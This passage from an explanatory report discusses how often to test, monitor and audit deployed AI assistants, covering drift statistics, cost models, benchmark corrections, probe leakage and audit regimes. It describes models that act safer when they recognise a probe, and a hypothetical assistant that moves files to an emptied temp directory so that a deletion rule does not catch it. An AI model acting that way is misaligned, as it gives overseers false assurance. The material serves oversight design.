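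Research on factory control charts also favours spreading observations out over time. In *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004) compared ways of using a fixed number of observations per unit of time. They concluded that taking single observations as often as possible works best with a cumulative-sum chart or a similar chart that combines evidence from successive observations. Their comparison covered gradual drifts, short-lived changes and permanent changes. They studied measured quantities such as a product's average size, which behave differently from rare yes-or-no failures, so the result supports daily probing only by analogy.

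Short-lived faults are the clearest reason to test daily. If a faulty server affects the assistant for two days, a weekly batch misses the fault five times out of seven. Daily testing runs about 200 probes during those two days.

However, each check may also have a fixed cost. If preparing the sandboxes and reading the results costs $50 each time, daily checks cost $300 a week more than one weekly batch. For an assistant that rarely changes, that money might be better spent on more probes.

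The sampling interval can vary. Reynolds, Amin and colleagues (1988), in *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals*, proposed taking the next sample soon after a suspicious result and waiting longer after a normal one. In the example above, the score reached 4.21 on Wednesday, nearly halfway to the line. The team could have run Thursday's and Friday's probes that evening and had its alarm two days earlier. It would need to include this rule when calculating the weekly false-alarm rate, because the faster schedule also makes some false alarms happen sooner.

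### Where the baseline comes from

The chart requires a baseline for normal behaviour. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that this is impractical for generative AI, because nobody can write down the full range of text a model normally produces. With a contract, a judge marks each run as a breach or not, so the team needs only the normal breach rate for each clause.

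Live conversations are harder to chart than probes. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that interactions with a deployed model depend on one another, since users react to earlier answers and those answers become part of the model's input. Ten breaches in one long session may have a single cause, and a chart that counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will raise too many false alarms. Running each probe in a fresh session avoids most of this dependence.

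The start of a long session also makes a poor baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several detectors on dialogues with deliberately scheduled drift. One cumulative-sum chart, tuned on GPT-4o mini, detected the drift in only 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Performance in ordinary dialogues had already begun to decline at the first turn, so the detectors had no stable period to use as a baseline. That fits the early shifts seen in coding sessions. For a per-round check, the team should take its baseline from fresh sessions of the reference version, before the decline starts.

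### The number and timing of audits

A public auditor may be able to make only a few checks a year. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company whose reported figure is 5 percentage points too favourable in each of 12 periods. One audit found the error after 5.0 periods, four regularly spaced audits after 2.0, and four audits at random times after 1.3 on average.

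The first comparison changes both the number of audits and their timing. Every audit in this part of the simulation detects the error, so each result is just the date of the first audit. A single audit at the start would have found the error immediately, sooner than either schedule of four audits.

The advantage of random timing is also specific to this setting, where the error exists from the beginning and only the timing of the first audit matters. If a change can happen at any moment during long-term monitoring, regular checks find it sooner. The average wait is 1.5 periods with a check every three periods, but 3 periods with checks at completely random times and the same average frequency, because a change is more likely to fall in one of the long gaps. However, schedules known in advance give weaker evidence, since good results on expected test days are a less reliable guide to other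 days.

### What another check is worth

So far the number of probes has been fixed. To decide how many checks to pay for, a team has to compare their cost with the losses from not knowing how the assistant behaves. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive a rule for this from a simple model.

They treat an assistant's reliability as a quantity that wanders at random. Just after a check, the team's estimate of it has variance *P*. Each week of wandering adds an amount *q*, the drift rate, so after *s* weeks the variance is *P* + *qs*. Over an interval of *h* weeks between checks, the average is *P* + *qh*/2. Let *c* be the cost of one check, and let *k*, the loss weight, be the weekly cost of each unit of variance. A high *k* means that acting on a wrong estimate does a lot of damage. The average weekly cost is then

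$$\text{cost}(h) = \frac{c}{h} + k\left(P + \frac{qh}{2}\right)$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. If each check is accurate enough that *P* hardly depends on *h*, the cost is lowest where the two effects cancel:

$$-\frac{c}{h^2} + \frac{kq}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{kq}}$$

Suppose a check uses 700 probes at $1 each, and the breach rate typically changes by 1 percentage point a week, so *q* is 1 squared point. If each squared point of uncertainty costs $50 a week, the best interval is √(1,400/50), or about 5.3 weeks. The team then spends about $132 a week on checks and loses another $132 a week to growing uncertainty. Weekly checks would raise the total from $265 to $725 a week.

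A rough guess at *k* is much better than none, because the square root in the rule reduces the effect of errors. If the team overestimates or underestimates *k* by a factor of four, its interval will be wrong by a factor of two, which raises the total of these two costs by only 25%. The square root also means that a check that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

The model fits gradual wandering better than sudden changes to a hosted model, but the same algebra works for those. Suppose harmful changes arrive at an average rate of *r* per week, each costs *L* per week until someone finds it, and the next check always finds it. The average wait is *h*/2, so *rL* simply takes the place of *kq*:

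$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rL}}$$

With one harmful change a year, a loss of $5,000 a week and a $700 check, the interval between checks is about 3.8 weeks. If the assistant could destroy customers' work and the loss were $50,000 a week, the interval would be 1.2 weeks. A monthly test is therefore reasonable for an expensive assistant that does moderate damage when it fails, but too infrequent for one that does a great deal of damage.

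### Fourteen batches of job interviews

Zhang and Esposito estimated the drift rate of Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. They used a checklist with nine groups of items, such as pauses, sound quality and the structure of the conversation.

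The scores depended more on the reviewer than on the date. Two reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, and one gave overall scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other. The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the batch and the reviewer together explained 16.2%. The stricter reviewer joined in May, just as Zara was improving. The raw average stayed almost flat, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

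A single correction for strictness would not have been enough. The reviewers differed by 1.40 standard deviations on pauses but hardly at all on whether the video froze, presumably because rating pauses requires a judgement of degree. The reviewer who was stricter overall also recorded a lower rate of critical failures, such as lost data, by about 2 percentage points in the same batches. If micro1 had replaced the more lenient reviewer with the stricter one, its critical failure rate would have appeared to fall without any change in Zara.

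To distinguish differences between reviewers from changes in the agent, Zhang and Esposito recommend that at least one reviewer score part of every batch and that two reviewers score interviews from the same batch. They recommend the same for AI judges, counting each new version of a judge as a new reviewer. This precaution is particularly important with a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up even a small, constant difference between judges until it triggers an alarm.

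With the reviewers accounted for, Zhang and Esposito could ask how long a batch of scores stays useful. They set aside the three dates when micro1 released new versions and measured the movement that remained. Reliability typically moved by 0.086 standard deviations a week without any recorded release. The largest shift around a release was 0.20. Squaring both numbers gives a first estimate of how many weeks it takes for uncertainty to reach that size:

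$$\frac{0.20^2}{0.086^2} \approx 5.4$$

The last batch's results were also somewhat uncertain, which reduces the figure to about five weeks. After that, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as that from its biggest release had happened.

The five-week figure is very imprecise, because fourteen batches are too few to estimate the rate of drift well. Its 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the unexplained movement came from one jump in late May rather than gradual drift, and without that jump the scores were consistent with no drift. The jump could have come from an unrecorded setting, an unannounced change to the model or a different mix of applicants. Another team should reuse the method rather than the five-week figure, particularly since this is a preliminary paper about one agent.

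Critical failures, which are closer to contract breaches, rose from 2.8% to 6.3% by May and then fell to 2.5% by August. After 12 weeks without a check, the forecast would have had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, so the firm would not have known whether it was near the best or the worst rate it had seen.

More frequent scoring would not have fixed gaps in the checklist. On a version of Zara that micro1 was testing before release, the reviewers' overall impression, which the form asked for in a general question, fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the checklist scores barely moved. The reviewers had noticed a serious problem that no checklist item covered.

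### Checks without repairs

Zhang and Esposito also prove that checking has no value if nobody can act on the result. If the team can't make repairs, or has committed to a repair schedule in advance, the assistant causes the same losses with or without checks, and the checks only add cost. Teams therefore have to set their testing and repair budgets together.

A check is often most valuable when the team can fix some faults but not all of them. Suppose one of two equally likely faults is causing a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1. A team with time for only one repair would guess right half the time and expect to gain 4. With a check to identify the fault, it would gain 9, so the check is worth 5. A team with time for both repairs could make both without checking and gain 8, so the check is worth only 1.

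micro1 got new scores every two weeks but changed the production version only three times in five months. Critical failures rose for about six weeks after the April release, then began to fall. Fixes may have been harder to produce than scores during that period, though the records would look the same if micro1 had chosen to combine many fixes into a few releases.

Support tickets provide a separate measure of whether users noticed an improvement. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, in line with the adjusted scores. But micro1 had no comparable group of interviews without evaluation, so Zhang and Esposito can't say whether checking caused the improvement. They calculated a break-even point instead. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month, so if each avoided ticket saved $100, the checks would pay for themselves by causing about 18% of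 the reduction in tickets measured in September.

Xie suggests that an alarm could lead to a human review, a fallback or the suspension of one feature, so a repair doesn't have to wait for a new release. For R01, the team could switch off the deletion tool within minutes and investigate later. It should decide on this response before choosing the sampling interval, because hourly checks are of little use if its only remedy is next month's release.

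### Suggested cadences

These cadences are inferences from the calculations and studies so far. A team should replace them with its own figures for cost, drift and harm as it collects them.

| Source of change | Suggested cadence (inference) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The team's edits to prompts, tools, settings or models | At every commit, before release | The date is known, so there is no need to wait |
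| Training on a company's own code or data | Full safety set at each new version | Harmless-looking data can weaken safety behaviour |
| Silent change to the hosted model | Cheap change test every hour, then the R01 probes if it raises an alarm | The cheap test costs almost nothing |
| New filter, routing rule or fault affecting only some requests | R01 probes daily if runs are cheap, and about monthly if they are expensive and the likely harm is moderate | The cheap test may miss these changes |
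| Long sessions | Early and late rounds, for each new model and each change to how sessions are summarised | Some shifts appear within a few steps, while lost instructions accumulate |
| Saved memory | Weekly at first, then less often if breach rates stay level | Notes build up with use, at an unknown rate |
| Code the assistant keeps extending | All current requirements after every commit | New work can break earlier features |
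| New judge or reviewer | Before the switch, with both scoring the same runs | A stricter judge looks like drift |
| Suspicious but inconclusive result | Next batch immediately, as Reynolds and colleagues propose | More evidence is worth most at this point |

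## What benchmarks and audits still do, and how monitoring fits with them

Monitoring compares an assistant with its own baseline, so a team could follow every schedule in that table and still have chosen the wrong assistant. If an assistant invents sources in 30% of its answers when the team takes the baseline, and still does so a year later, no drift alarm will sound. A contract would expose the problem, but only if it included a tolerated rate for invented sources.

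Benchmarks, expert testing and monitoring answer different questions:

| Question | Method that suits it | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these assistants is safer? | One-shot benchmark | Tasks, settings and date | The assistant |
| How bad is the worst behaviour anyone can provoke? | Adversarial testing by experts | The assistant | The inputs, which the experts keep changing |
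| Has this assistant changed? | Monitoring | Contract, probes and judge | The version or the date |

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, makes a similar separation for medical and financial software. Zhou lists six kinds of risk and gives each its own tests, such as regression tests for instability under change and a collection of hostile prompts for deliberate misuse.

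### What monitoring can't replace

A buyer choosing between two coding assistants gets little help from their makers' monitoring records. One maker may report a 2% breach rate on R01 and the other 4% on its own deletion rule, but their probes, judges and definitions of deletion will all differ. A benchmark tests both assistants on the same tasks, and it can cover a wider range of issues than one team's contract. Zhou cites HELM, a benchmark that scores models on qualities such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, as evidence that a model with strong general knowledge can still do badly on safety or bias.

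Expert testing differs from both because the expert isn't interested in an average. A breach rate averages over fixed probes, whereas someone attacking the assistant before release is looking for

$$\max_{x}\; \Pr(\text{breach} \mid x)$$

where *x* can be any input the attacker is able to think of. A single prompt that makes the assistant wipe a disk nine times out of ten is a serious finding, even if hardly any ordinary user would type it. Adding that prompt to a set of 100 probes would raise the average breach rate by less than one percentage point.

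Experts may also need access that a monitoring team rarely has. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, that finding the upper limit of a system's risks depends on testing versions without the safeguards. Only the developer can supply those versions. A test before release can also keep a dangerous system from reaching users, while monitoring can only shorten the time they are exposed to it.

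However, adversarial testing results are hard to compare over time. If two experts find three successful attacks in March and ten experts find eight in June, the assistant may have become less safe, or the larger group may have searched more thoroughly.

### When the score moves and the model doesn't

Running a benchmark every month seems an easy way to turn it into monitoring. The work of METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, shows what can go wrong. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It assumes that the chance of success on a task of length *t* follows a curve:

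$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers for each model from about 230 tasks, most of which the model attempts eight times.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also penalised large values of *β*. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes this as a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although their records of passes and failures had not changed.

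An invented example shows how the slope can have this effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of three-hour tasks, and the curve has to pass through that point. With *β* at 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at 12.3 hours. With *β* at 0.7, it falls faster and reaches 50% at 10.1 hours, so the time horizon drops by 18%. But the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time rises from about 73 minutes to 83. METR's correction also generally raised the 80% figures.

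A chart with METR figures copied in February and new ones added in April would have mixed two methods. The mistake had inflated the time horizons of strong models and tended to reduce those of weak ones, which made progress look faster than it was. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct this, so the whole series had to be recalculated from the original results.

METR had also changed the tasks. In January, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included, and that only 5 of the 31 long tasks have measured human times, while the rest rely on estimates. METR therefore lists results from the old and new suites as separate versions.

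A benchmark also becomes less stable as models approach its upper limit, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon of any model when METR examined the problem in March, was close to that limit. When METR replaced the model's results on every task shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it could fall more steeply.

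The broad trend still holds. A 20% correction is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and with the roughly sixfold growth in time horizons in the nine months after METR's first paper on them. One of that paper's main authors writes in a separate January note that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026). The correction matters most when comparing two models released a few weeks apart, and monitoring teams look for differences that small. Whenever a team corrects its own software, it should recalculate every earlier point, including the baseline, from its saved logs.

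### Probes that leak into training

Repeated testing exposes probes to the company hosting the model more often than a one-shot benchmark does. A team that runs 100 probes a day sends that company 36,500 test requests a year. If the company trains on customers' requests, a later model may have been trained on the probes, and its breach rate will then fall even if it behaves no better in other situations.

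METR's suite allows a rough check for leaks, because about 15% of its tasks are public. For most models, leaving these out changes the time horizon by 5–10% in either direction. For Opus 4.6, it cut the figure by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can matter rather than a leak.

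A monitoring team can run a cleaner version of this check by writing two sets of probes together, using one routinely and keeping the other away from any hosted model until there is a new model to test. Suppose the reference version breaks R01 in 2% of runs on both sets, while the new model breaks it in 1% of 400 runs on the familiar set and 5% of 400 runs on the reserved one. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and the two sets were equally difficult for the reference version, so a leak is a likely explanation. The test exposes the reserved set, so the team then needs to write another. If the team can't run the reference version without exposing the reserved probes, it has to judge their difficulty another way, which weakens the comparison.

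Brundage and colleagues recommend that outside auditors use secure test environments in which the company can't watch or influence the tests. Such environments make it harder for the company to prepare its model for particular questions.

### Models that recognise a test

Keeping probes secret doesn't help if a model can tell that an unfamiliar request is a test. Suppose an assistant breaks R01 in 6% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises none of the probes in March and half of them in June, the measured rate falls from 6% to 3%. The assistant appears to have improved, but it has only become better at recognising probes. If it recognised the same share of probes each time, the comparison would be less misleading, though the measured rates would still be too low.

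Realistic probes reduce the problem. Model outputs in Lim and Neo's audits rarely showed suspicion of a test, but a model may recognize a test without this showing in its output, so some testers want to see its reasoning as well. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, limited access to the internal reasoning of two models so that it could test them for scheming. Similar access would let a tester look for signs that a model recognized a test, but most companies that buy a model through an API don't have it.

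Teams do have records of their own assistant's work. If the breach rate on probes halves while the rate in ordinary sessions stays the same, the team should suspect that the assistant recognises the probes. The comparison is imperfect because users' requests also change, but it includes sessions that nobody designed as tests. This is probably the best available reply to the objection that an assistant may recognise probes, and it requires the team to look at real traffic.

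### Private data and unread alarms

Real sessions may contain passwords, customer records and unpublished code. Gomez and colleagues list handling large volumes of sensitive data securely among the main burdens of continuous auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few auditors working on site see some of the material, or having an AI system summarise it.

For a rule like R01, a program running inside the company's own systems can do most of the reading. If the assistant handles 10,000 sessions a week, 1,000 of which include a deletion, and breaks the rule in 2% of those 1,000, the program flags about 20 sessions. A person then reads those 20 instead of all 10,000. For clauses that depend on meaning, the team can review a small random sample and rely mainly on probes, which contain no user data.

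Alarms can also go unanswered if they come so often that they wear people out. Frequent audits can have a similar effect, which Gomez and colleagues call "assurance fatigue", as engineers and safety staff spend more and more of their time answering auditors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to look at it. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning them to interrupt people less often. The paper gives no figures for false alarms, so an outsider can't tell how well this has worked.

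A stricter alarm line helps, for the reasons given in the discussion of commits. Teams can also plan for alarms that nobody answers. A commit that raised an alarm should stay blocked until someone responds, and if an alarm about R01 in live use goes unanswered for an hour or so, the deletion tool should switch itself off. Monitoring software can fail silently too, and Gomez and colleagues mention the possible "infinite regress" of audit tools that themselves need auditing. A practical way to stop the regress is an occasional drill, in which someone puts a deliberately damaged version of the assistant through the check without warning the people on duty and measures how long they take to respond.

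### When developers test again

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. These frameworks would be the natural place to state which events require a new evaluation. In principle, a framework can require that, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, protection reach a certain level before work continues. The developer would also have to recheck the safeguards over the life of the model, because new attacks can weaken them even if the model stays the same.

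*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without defining them measurably. Without a measurable condition, outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed a threshold or predict with much confidence when the developer would test it again.

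Two of the findings resemble faults that can undermine a monitoring contract. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. This works like a moving baseline, because every company can become less careful without any of them falling behind. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues note that, without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible revision from a loosening of standards.

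The scores describe written commitments as of 2025, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The standard was also demanding for such a young practice. But a company that combined the best commitments its peers had already made would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

### Matching audits to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing more often the things that change faster. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would run continuously on whatever changes fastest, such as API behaviour and settings. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, including the model version and safety configuration, and would lapse or go back for review if any of them changed materially.

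Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change. A behavioural contract could provide part of one. For example, an auditor could certify an assistant on the condition that its breach rate for R01 stays within 3 percentage points of the baseline, as measured by a test that can reliably detect a rise of that size. Setting such a condition would be much harder for a vague clause, or for an ability that no probe measures.

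Cost limits how often full audits can happen. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the most basic of their four levels of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. That would pay for roughly 430 to 860 checks of R01 at the earlier price of $700 each, but those checks can't reveal whether a company's managers overrule its safety staff. The second level costs about $1 million or more and includes verifying that the model the auditors examined is the one people are using. Cheap tests for silent changes could help with that verification. The third level looks very difficult with today's methods, and the fourth looks infeasible.

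Gomez and colleagues consider the same problem from inside a company. They studied internal audit, a function that reports to the board and stays independent of the teams it reviews, and compared four options:

| Frequency | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Governance and stable systems | Findings can go out of date months before the next audit |
| Twice a year or quarterly | The fastest-changing, highest-risk areas, or repeated follow-up after an incident | Takes a lot of staff time, and is rare even in other high-risk industries |
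| When an unexpected event occurs | An incident or a sudden change | Gives limited assurance, and disrupts teams that may already be handling an emergency |
| Continuous and automated | Technical controls, such as access and logging | Needs investment, specialist skills and secure data handling |

They expect findings about a model's own behaviour to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. They put the time between major model releases at about 110 days, so a company that audited its models once a year could go through three releases between audits. New York's yearly fairness audits have the same weakness. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or between a third and a half of the time between releases. Audits are therefore too slow to catch most changes in behaviour. They are better used to check that the monitoring works: whether the contract covers the serious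 risks, whether anyone has quietly reset the baseline, and what happened after each alarm.

### The EU's monitoring duty

*Article 72* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to show whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the risk. Article 72 doesn't specify how often to test, how many tests to run or how large a change matters.

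Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The amending regulation that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) adopted in July kept that date for Article 72 but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as biometric identification and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. According to an earlier working paper from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Article 72 therefore probably has no practical effect before the two later dates, although this is an inference and neither document states it directly.

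Most systems already on the market by then will come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If an assistant's makers edit it every week, someone will have to decide which edit was significant, and a record of per-commit checks would be useful evidence. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, which could leave providers only three months before the first of the later dates.

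### From an incident to a new test

Like a fixed contract, a safety framework can miss a harm that nobody has foreseen, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had almost no commitment to look for unknown risks. OpenAI described a recent example in July 2026. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned its observations into new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It reports that improving the model's results on the new tests also made it safer in actual use. OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no figures, but its account is consistent with the argument that use reveals failures that earlier tests didn't anticipate.

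Release tests, monitoring and incidents therefore form a cycle. Before release, for example, the coding assistant goes through a broad benchmark, attacks by experts and the full set of R01 probes, with reasoning both on and off. The R01 probes set its baseline. Monitoring then runs for several months without an alarm, until a user reports that a folder has vanished overnight. The assistant had moved the folder to a temporary directory, which the computer empties every night. R01 covers only deletions, and the program that judges it detected only a move.

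The team first blocks moves to temporary directories. It finds from its saved logs that similar cases began with a prompt edit in June, so it knows which users to warn. It then issues a new version of the contract with a clause on moving files to places where they may be lost, and writes 40 probes for that clause. The developers who repair the assistant see only 20 of these. The other 20 use different directories and file types.

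The team runs the new probes on the reference version, the faulty version and the repaired one. If the faulty version passes them, the probes don't reproduce the incident and need rewriting. If the repaired version passes the 20 probes that the developers saw but fails the reserved ones, the repair is too narrow. Once it passes both sets, the team adds the new probes to the permanent set and runs the release test again on the repaired assistant.
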